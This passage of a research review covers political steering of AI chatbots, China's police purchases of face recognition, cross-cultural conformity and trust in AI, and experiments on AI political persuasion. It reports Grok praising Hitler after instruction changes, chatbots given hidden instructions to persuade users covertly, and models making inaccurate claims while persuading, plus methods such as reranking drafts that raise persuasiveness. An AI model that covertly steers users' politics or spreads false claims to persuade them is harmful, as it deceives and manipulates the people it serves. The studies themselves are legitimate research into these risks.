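Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the next update moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed the shift within days. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes these results. On 15 July xAI restored the "politically incorrect"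 wording.

This is the best-documented case of deliberate steering by a company. Musk stated his aim, his company changed Grok's instructions, and repeating the same questions showed how the answers changed. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests that much of the slant came from a few sentences in the instructions. But the same changes moved many answers in the direction Musk didn't want, so instructions are an imprecise way to steer a model.

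### Government purchasing: the "woke AI" order

President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies detailed rules in December.

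Under these rules, a developer may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Sellers must provide a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for standing instructions, results from paired prompts, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the office extends them.

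Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out that the guidance uses the word "woke" only when it cites the order's title, and otherwise reads much like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because people will always dispute what counts as bias, an administration can use contracts to discipline developers whose politics it dislikes. Both readings are reasonable. The paperwork requirements are mild and some would help auditors, but the guidance doesn't define a neutral answer, and officials decide which answers break the rules.

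Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory ones in May. Whether the models changed is much less clear. Barmettler compared older and newer versions of 12 models and found that six had moved one way and six the other. The data ended in March 2026, too early to test the new contracts, although companies could already have reacted to the order itself. In May, Phan and colleagues still found large differences in how leading models treated the two sides. Neither study isolates the order's effect, so for now the order shows that a government tried to steer models, but there is no clear evidence that it succeeded.

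### How far models move when pushed

Researchers can also measure how easily a model's answers change when it is asked to play a character. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven downloadable models take the Political Compass Test while impersonating 200,000 invented people. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to these people's descriptions moved the three largest models about 5 points to the economic right and 7 towards authoritarianism, on scales from −10 to 10. The label "left-libertarian" moved them only 1 to 2 points left and about 2 towards libertarianism, because they started on the left-libertarian side and had less room to move that way. Some small models moved in the opposite direction from the label, including Qwen2.5-7B, which moved almost 3 points to the economic right when told to be left-libertarian.

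In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model in its standing instructions to answer as a left- or right-wing person had little effect on most of the models they tested. Slanted examples in the user's message worked better, and more examples moved the answers further. But when the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved opposite to the intended direction, although two small GPT-5 models and Google's Gemma 2 still moved as intended. Much of the apparent change in ideology therefore probably came from how models answer yes-or-no questions.

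A short test can make a model look easier or harder to steer than it is. Grok's operator changed the model's answers with standing instructions, a method that worked poorly for Bianchi and colleagues. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tried several ways of prompting nine models on 24 issues and found a stable position in 118 of the 216 pairs of model and issue. Changing the language of the question affected answers most.

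A small amount of extra training can also change a model. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to raise a small model's score for matching tone and framing from 21% to 62%, higher than any leading model they tested. They were aiming for balance, but whoever runs such training chooses what counts as balanced.

### Whether models yield more to left-wing users

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, tested whether models agree equally with everyone, in which case they would not favour either side overall. They rebuilt 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org as conversations with a model, using arguments real people had written. By the fifth message, the models accepted the argument of 39% of left-wing users, 16% of right-wing users and 3% of those on the radical right.

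The gap could arise because left-wing users often defend positions the models already favour. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which simulated users of every political orientation argued for both sides of the same propositions. After adjustment for other differences, models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. When users argued for a conservative position, models accepted the argument from 37% of left-wing users but only 11% of radical-right users.

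These conversations contained no party labels, so the models could infer a user's politics only from the reasons the user gave. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching. The results may therefore reflect a preference for left-wing reasons rather than for left-wing users.

Agreement with the user still had some effect. Acceptance of conservative positions rose from 7% after one message to 27% after five, while acceptance of progressive positions rose from 40% to 68%. But the political gap also remained when both sides took part in the same conversation, where a model can't agree with both.

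The researchers then trained two models on the same 52,304 topics, using articles either from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia. In the smaller model, left-wing users' advantage over right-wing users was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, the figures were 8.6 and 0.1. This result suggests that changing the training articles can remove a left-wing advantage, although Krugman wrote that nobody could make an AI friendly to Trump's movement "without also making it vile and insane". The study covered only downloadable Qwen and Llama models, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT, Claude or Grok treat their users.

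### What an outside audit can show about intent

An auditor who changes one word in a request, or one instruction to the model, can show that the change caused a different answer. Finding out why a developer built the model that way is much harder. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

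Even the text of an instruction may not show who wanted it. In February 2025, X users found that xAI had told Grok not to name Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa after a staff member, apparently acting alone, added a warning about it. Outsiders could see what Grok did but had to rely on xAI's account of who had authorised the changes to its instructions.

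Behavior that looks like deliberate steering may be a side effect. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, as though xAI had trained it to be loyal to him. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with Musk or xAI. This explanation is plausible, but hidden training for loyalty could have produced the same searches.

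Records are better evidence of intent than a model's answers are. Pan and Xu quote a report on a 2025 campaign in which China's internet regulator praises named companies for blocking politically sensitive content more accurately. For a private developer, an auditor would need dated instructions, guidelines for raters, and messages about why staff changed them.

A test that finds no political steering also does not rule it out. Auditors can ask only the questions they think of, and a model's training data may include well-known questionnaires. An ordinary test of political balance would probably miss a loyalty that someone had built into the model if it affected only a few rare requests.

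## Field and cross-national data on surveillance, conformity and acceptance of AI

Researchers need data on people, not just tests of a model, to learn how a population will respond to it. Some of the most detailed data comes from the Chinese police, who bought large amounts of face-recognition software in the 2010s. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied these purchases in *AI-tocracy* and concluded that AI reduces protest and that selling it to the police makes AI companies more innovative.

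### Protest and police purchases in China

The researchers measured unrest using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to a list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies. They identified 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security bodies. A contract signed by a police department in Heilongjiang in 2018 specified a system covering at least 30 million people.

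Beraja and colleagues count protests in China from news reports, which censorship could distort. They say that China's censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that counts based on Radio Free Asia are very similar.

They then followed each prefecture (an administrative area smaller than a province) over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

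A local economic slump could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used the weather as a more or less random cause of unrest. Thunder can keep people at home, and it has little to do with police budgets. A statistical procedure picked the combinations of 18 weather variables that best predicted unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. When the researchers counted only this predicted unrest, purchases rose by up to 0.38 standard deviations. But the procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24. The effect is fairly clearly positive, but the lower estimates are a safer guide to its size.

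The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Departments that reorganise their staff in this way probably intend to use the software.

### Whether the technology reduced protest

Comparing protest in places with more and less police AI would be misleading, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had a smaller effect where the police already had more face recognition. Leaving out the adjustments for place, time and local economy, their main estimate is

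$$U = 0.92\,W - 0.01\,A - 0.23\,(W \times A)$$

U is unrest, W is how favourable the weather is to protest, and A is the amount of face recognition the police have already bought, all measured in standard deviations from their averages. Where A is average, weather one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where A is one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. In average weather (W = 0), face recognition makes almost no difference to unrest. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, but a larger combined stock of cameras and face recognition reduced the effect of the weather by more than half.

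Unlike the weather, the police's stock of AI isn't close to random, since a well-run city might buy more AI and also deal with grievances better. To check this, the researchers looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found that it had no clear effect on unrest. Past unrest and local leaders' hopes of promotion didn't explain the result either.

These checks help, but the main estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about twice the reported effect. The difference between the estimates for police AI and other public AI is only about 1.5 times its standard error, assuming the two estimates are independent, so it could be due to chance. The study is reasonable evidence that face recognition can suppress protest, but much weaker evidence of how strongly it does so.

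In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". The police can use it to identify new faces at a protest or follow suspects afterwards, and people who know this may stay at home. Those who do are complying, but they may dislike the government as much as before.

The police bought the technology after people had resisted, and it had a measurable effect only when conditions favoured protest, so these data don't suggest that the population was compliant to begin with. Beraja and colleagues did not measure collectivism, obedience or opinion, so they could not test whether any of these predicts how well face recognition works on people. They compared only Chinese prefectures, and the same cameras might deter Parisians just as well. They also say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

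They also found that a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, in the two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest. About half of these were for commercial customers. Police contracts bring money and access to government data, which companies can reuse to train other products. The contractors were also about three times as likely to start exporting, and there was no sign that their rivals produced less.

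Companies that win police contracts may already be better than others, so the researchers compared them with companies that won contracts from other agencies in the same places. The police contractors again produced more products, but in one version of the analysis, which controlled for company and contract size, the gap fell to four products and could have been due to chance. If the finding is right, unrest leads police to buy surveillance technology, and those purchases help companies develop better products that other governments can then buy. Police would have less reason to make those purchases if the population were perfectly compliant.

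### Conformity in 17 countries

The popular argument that AI control favours collectivist populations also depends on those populations conforming more. The main evidence that they do comes from Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996), which combined 133 experiments using Asch's line-judging task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries.

For each experiment, Bond and Smith took the difference in errors between people under group pressure and people without it, and divided it by the standard deviation among those under pressure. The average was 0.92, a large effect. Participants gave the group's wrong answer 29% of the time on average, ranging from 0% to 60% across experiments.

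Bond and Smith then scored each country on individualism or collectivism using three surveys of values. Hofstede had surveyed employees of a multinational company, Shalom Schwartz had surveyed teachers and students, and Fons Trompenaars had surveyed staff at 30 companies, most of them managers. With all three sets of scores, people in more collectivist countries conformed more. The scores predicted conformity better than group size, the share of women or any other feature of the experiments did.

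With Hofstede's scores, each extra point of individualism was associated with a conformity effect 0.007 smaller. Two countries 50 points apart, about half the scale's range, would therefore differ by 0.35. That difference is substantial, but since the average effect was 0.92, one would still expect plenty of conformity in the more individualist country.

The sample is much better for studying Americans than for comparing cultures. The United States supplied 97 of the 133 experiments, ten countries supplied one each, and none took place in mainland China. Bond and Smith treated each experiment as independent evidence, although all experiments from the same country share one collectivism score, so their result is less certain than it would be with 133 independent experiments. The full model, which combined Hofstede's scores with all the features of the experiments, explained only about 18%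 of the variation in conformity.

Bond and Smith also didn't measure the participants' own values. They assumed that students in each country resembled the people surveyed there, some of whom had answered decades earlier. They argue that this probably made culture's influence look smaller than it is, as random errors in a measure usually do. But because they didn't measure each participant's values, something else about the countries, such as how students learn to treat a professor's instructions, could explain the pattern.

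A country's level of conformity can also change. Conformity in the American experiments declined steadily from the early 1950s, when Asch began his work. Bond and Smith suggest that rising individualism could explain the decline.

Even if the difference between countries is real, it may not extend to what people privately believe, because people in Asch's experiment mostly go along with the group in public but keep their own opinion. Bond and Smith point out that in cultures that value harmony, "tactfulness" may be a better name for this than conformity. A tactful person may agree with a chatbot in front of colleagues but ignore it in private.

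Conformity also depends on who is applying the pressure. Participants in the American experiments conformed less when the majority belonged to another group. Some psychologists think collectivists distinguish more sharply between their own group and others, and would therefore resist outsiders more than individualists do. Bond and Smith couldn't test this, because no experiment in their collection had asked participants whether they saw the others as part of their own group. In most of the experiments, the majority were strangers but probably fellow students. A chatbot run by a distant ministry is very different from a group of fellow students, so Bond and Smith's result gives little reason to expect collectivists to believe it.

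### Japan and the problem of national labels

The evidence that Japan is collectivist is surprisingly poor, although it is the usual example of a collectivist country. Takano and Osaka's *An Unsupported Common View* reviewed 15 studies comparing Japanese people with Americans. Fourteen did not support the belief that the Japanese are more collectivist, and the remaining one had little to do with collectivism as people ordinarily understand it. Cambridge University Press' *culture is destiny* (2024) traces the stereotype to a Western visitor in the 1880s. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict popularised it after the Second World War in *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword*.

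A blog post, Japan Late Bloomer's *Paper Review* (2024), describes an experiment by Takano and Sogon in which Japanese students conformed 22.5% of the time, compared with 36.8% for Asch's American students. This exaggerates the difference, because American conformity later fell. The closest replications of Asch's experiment in Bond and Smith's collection averaged 25%, so the Japanese students were fairly typical. The Bern students mentioned earlier conformed more often than that, although Switzerland is rated as individualist.

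But Japanese students do not always conform at that rate. One of the largest effects in Bond and Smith's collection, 3.11, came from a Japanese experiment in which the majority were the participants' friends. Conformity was much lower when the majority were strangers. A single figure for Japanese conformity leaves out this difference, which would matter to anyone trying to influence people.

Psychologists still disagree about the review. Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, call its conclusion "misguided" and criticise its method. Vignoles (2018), in *The “common view” and the “cultural binary”*, accepts the conclusion and thinks the stereotype reflects a wider habit of dividing the world's cultures into two kinds. Matsumoto (2018), in *Time to rethink the common view*, also accepts it but points out that the studies compared individuals, so Japan's institutions, media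 and social norms could be collectivist even if its people aren't unusually so.

Matsumoto also points out that Japan ranked 40th of 83 countries on Hofstede's individualism scale, while the United States ranked first. Japan looks collectivist largely because researchers keep comparing it with the United States. That is a good reason to check a country's score before calling its people collectivist. The scale is still useful, and Bond and Smith got similar results from three different surveys.

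### Collectivist countries and mass resistance

Whether people in collectivist countries accept autocracy more readily is a separate question from whether they conform in line-judgment experiments. Gorodnichenko and Roland found that collectivist countries were less democratic, but also that their autocracies broke down more often. They measured what kind of government each country had. People may live under an autocracy because they approve of it, because they fear something worse, or because the army would shoot them if they resisted, and the country's democracy score would be the same in all three cases.

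Mass resistance has often occurred in countries that score as collectivist on Hofstede's scale. Crowds in Manila helped drive Ferdinand Marcos from power in 1986, and protests and riots preceded Suharto's resignation in Indonesia in 1998. In Bangladesh, a student movement forced Sheikh Hasina to flee in August 2024 after her security forces had killed hundreds of people. When South Korea's president declared martial law that December, citizens gathered outside the National Assembly while its members voted to overturn the order, and he was out of office within months.

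These cases rule out the claim that people who put their group first will always obey whoever governs them. They can't show that resistance is more common in collectivist countries, because they were chosen for the fact that people resisted.

### Trust in AI in 47 countries

Surveys of attitudes to AI seem at first to support the popular argument. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Their report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, describes a wide gap between advanced and emerging economies, as classified by the International Monetary Fund.

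| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept the use of AI | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Have had some AI training | 50% | 32% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |

India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt stood out among emerging economies for their positive attitudes toward AI and high use of it. Several of these countries are collectivist, but the emerging economies in the study also include Hungary and Poland, which score as individualist on Hofstede's scale. Among the advanced economies, Norway, Switzerland and Singapore had comparatively positive attitudes, and of these only Singapore scores as collectivist. Gillespie and colleagues grouped countries by economy, so their comparison doesn't separate culture from wealth.

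A country's high score for trust in AI also doesn't mean that its people accept surveillance or police use of AI. The survey asked about AI in general and about three uses: generative AI, healthcare and human resources. A patient who trusts software to read a scan may object strongly to a police camera outside the clinic. People were also generally less confident in governments than in universities and healthcare institutions to use AI in the public interest.

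### Income, experience and fear of answering frankly

Differences in income, rather than culture, may explain the gap. Where doctors and tutors are scarce or expensive, a free chatbot may be a big improvement. In rich countries, it competes with good services and may threaten well-paid jobs. Consistent with this, people in emerging economies reported more benefits from AI and were more likely to think the benefits outweigh the risks. The gap remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, but those controls do not account for differences in public services or economic prospects.

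The emerging economies also had more experience with AI, which might help explain their greater trust, since people who have had AI training tend to trust it more. But in the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in late 2022, trust had fallen in most by the new survey, even though employees' use of AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to three quarters. Perhaps trust leads people to try AI, and they then learn its faults through regular use.

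In the researchers' statistical model, beliefs about institutions had the strongest influence on trust in AI. People trusted AI more if they thought the laws were adequate and had confidence in the organisations using it. A Norwegian who trusts the courts and a Saudi who trusts the government may give the same answer for different reasons.

Saudi respondents may also be afraid to say they distrust AI. People in an autocracy have good reason to doubt a survey's promise of anonymity. This fear probably affects answers about police surveillance more than answers about healthcare software, because criticising police surveillance means criticising the state. Fear can't explain the whole gap, because trust was also high in India and Nigeria, which hold competitive elections.

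Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They give half the participants three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I accept face recognition in my street". Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, unless they agree with all or none of them. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference of 0.5 means that about 50% accept face recognition. If 80% say they accept it when asked directly, up to 30 percentage points of that support may come from fear or politeness. The method is much safer than taking an autocracy's polls at face value, but it needs large samples and assumes that the extra statement doesn't change answers to the others.

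Online surveys also underrepresent some groups. Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to each country's population by age, sex and region where they could, but half of all participants had a university education, and graduates trust AI more than other people do. In a country where few people have degrees or good internet access, the survey may represent the urban middle class better than the whole population.

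### Why country averages don't describe individuals

Even if perfect surveys showed that people in collectivist countries trust AI more on average, it wouldn't follow that collectivist people trust it more, let alone that AI can steer them more easily. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. Matsumoto notes that Hofstede himself warned against using his national scores this way.

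In the AI trust survey, for example, trust was higher in emerging economies, which are mostly poorer, but people with higher incomes reported more trust than people with lower incomes. The difference between countries therefore doesn't show that poorer people trust AI more. Living in a poor country and having a low income affect a person's view of AI differently.

The same can happen with steering. Researchers could show people in two countries the same AI-written message and measure how much it shifts support for a policy.

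| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are collectivist | 70% | 30% |
| Effect on collectivists | 5 points | 1 point |
| Effect on individualists | 9 points | 5 points |
| Average effect | 6.2 points | 3.8 points |

The average for A is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2, and the average for B is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8. A, the more collectivist country, is easier to steer, yet in both countries collectivists are harder to steer than individualists. Something else about A makes everyone there more susceptible. Perhaps the government has closed the independent newspapers, so people have fewer facts to judge the message by.

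A government that used the national averages to target its propaganda would target the wrong people. Comparing more countries wouldn't solve this, because press freedom, income and collectivism tend to vary together. Finding out whether collectivists are easier to steer requires randomised experiments on individuals.

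## Experiments on how far AI moves political opinion

People who talk to a chatbot that argues for a political position usually move several points towards it on a 100-point scale. Most of that change disappears within months, and a chatbot that slips its arguments into everyday conversations has far less effect. These averages come from large randomised experiments, and anyone who claims that one kind of person is unusually easy to steer has to compare that group's change in opinion with them.

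### Chatbots in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans each hold a short conversation with an AI model before the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned the model to support either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Before the conversation, participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump) and wrote about the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them. The model received these answers and exchanged three rounds of messages with each participant, searching the web when necessary. Participants then rated their preference again.

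People who had talked to the pro-Harris model ended 2.9 points closer to Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. Because the models pushed in opposite directions, each moved people by only about 1.5 points if they were equally effective. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points, and among those who talked to the pro-Trump model, Trump's share rose by 1.4. So the chatbots probably did better than advertising, but by less than the 2.9-point gap implies.

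The gaps were more than three times as large in Canada and Poland, where the researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections. They also told some of the models there not to use facts or evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap between opposing models | Gap when models avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
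| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Americans may have been harder to persuade about Trump because they had been hearing about him for almost a decade. An experiment on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. About 500 people discussed the proposal with a model that argued either for or against it. Among the 193 without strong views, the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart.

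The researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed its real instructions only afterwards. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive an AI is when people have reason to think it is impartial. A chatbot openly branded by a political party might be less persuasive.

Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues calculated this from how much of each person's immediate change remained, which is a less direct measure than the remaining difference between the two groups.

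Supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success among the 27 strategies the models used. Some of the claims the models presented as facts were false, even though the researchers had told them to be accurate. In all three countries, models supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published the same month by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested which changes to a model make it more persuasive. The study collected more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the results measure the effect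 of one model by itself.

A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 41% more.

Larger models were more persuasive, but differences in post-training could matter more than size. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points. A developer can therefore make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger, perhaps without intending to.

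The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. Models became more persuasive when they drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. Downloadable Llama models moved opinion by 7.3 points without this method and by 2.3 points more with it, while leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points. With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political group with little money could therefore build a similarly persuasive model without any developer being able to prevent it.

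Instructions mattered about as much. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and so did "deep canvassing", a technique campaigners use to draw out a voter's own experiences. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less than post-training or the instruction to use facts.

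Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional human checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would also make four times as many claims, and 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average.

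The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to produce dozens of facts probably runs out of accurate ones. A propagandist would gain little by asking for lies, but the audience would still hear many false claims.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

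### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose which policies to argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The most persuasive debater won £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans, even though these conditions favoured them.

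| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with a non-political chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with software that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards and used more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

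The AI wrote faster and at greater length than the debaters. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI began answering in under a second and wrote 294 words. So the researchers made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds and keep to roughly the debaters' length. With these limits, the models did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

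Slowing the AI cut the number of factual claims it made from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The groups of humans and AI models that made more claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from quantity, not special insight into human psychology. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The result also suggests that this advantage could shrink in speech, where nobody can say 300 words in a second, although the researchers tested only text.

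They then tested whether the AI could change behaviour as well as opinion. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more. Typing may not have suited the canvassers. Giving away part of a small bonus is also much easier than changing one's vote, though the participants did give up real money.

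The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between them was 1.5 points. When people from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

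### Covert argument in everyday use

All of these experiments paid people to discuss a political subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built it with web search, voice and image features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the voters into three groups for the next eight weeks.

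One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, only where it fitted naturally, and had to make its case in one or two sentences. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

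Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and it is not distinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no question alone.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen the subject because it relates to jobs, money and automation. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention of basic income.

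A simple formula shows how much of the tenfold difference this explains:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

The covert chatbot argued its side at least once to about 51% of the group. If it had no effect on the rest, its effect on the people it reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The open conversation still had five times that effect, so the covert chatbot's few chances to argue explain only a factor of two in the difference between them.

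Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how little the covert chatbot said about basic income. Its sentences on the subject totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

The groups also differed in timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on people the chatbot reached was 0.14, twice as large. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

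The study can't show which method would have had more effect months later, because the researchers cancelled a planned second survey after seeing how small the covert effect was. In the 2026 British experiments, the AI's effect faded to about a seventh of its original size. If the open conversation's effect had faded as much, it would have fallen to around 0.05, close to the effect of covert argument. The owner of a popular chatbot could also keep a covert campaign going for years. But the weekly surveys showed no sign of the covert effect growing with time, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue covertly were no more persuaded.

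### A slanted chatbot that hides its aim

Before the basic income test, the same researchers ran another experiment on their platform. They told the chatbot to present either a favourable or a balanced view of social media. They paid participants to discuss social media with it, without telling them about the slant.

The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about five times the covert effect on basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. This chatbot's aim was also hidden, so secrecy doesn't seem to explain why the basic income campaign was weak. A slanted chatbot can meaningfully influence opinion when people are discussing the subject, and users may ask about social media, crime or a war without prompting.

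This setup resembles the politically slanted models described earlier more closely than a chatbot that argues with its users does. A government that trains a model on favourable articles about itself only needs the model to answer in the government's favour when a citizen asks about politics, not to bring politics up. Velez and colleagues had people discuss the subject just once, so the experiment doesn't show what years of slanted answers would do.

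### From experiments to elections

Very few people volunteer for studies like these. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to find their 3,160 participants, who were more Democratic and more politically engaged than other voters in the three states. The British participants take online surveys for money. Weighting the results of the 2025 experiments to match the UK population by age, sex and education hardly changed them, but the weighting doesn't correct for people's willingness to spend ten minutes arguing with an AI.

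Reaching people is a bigger problem than persuading them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. If a campaign's chatbot moved everyone who talked to it by 10 points, but only 2% of voters talked to it, average opinion would move by 0.2 points, which would matter only in a very close race.

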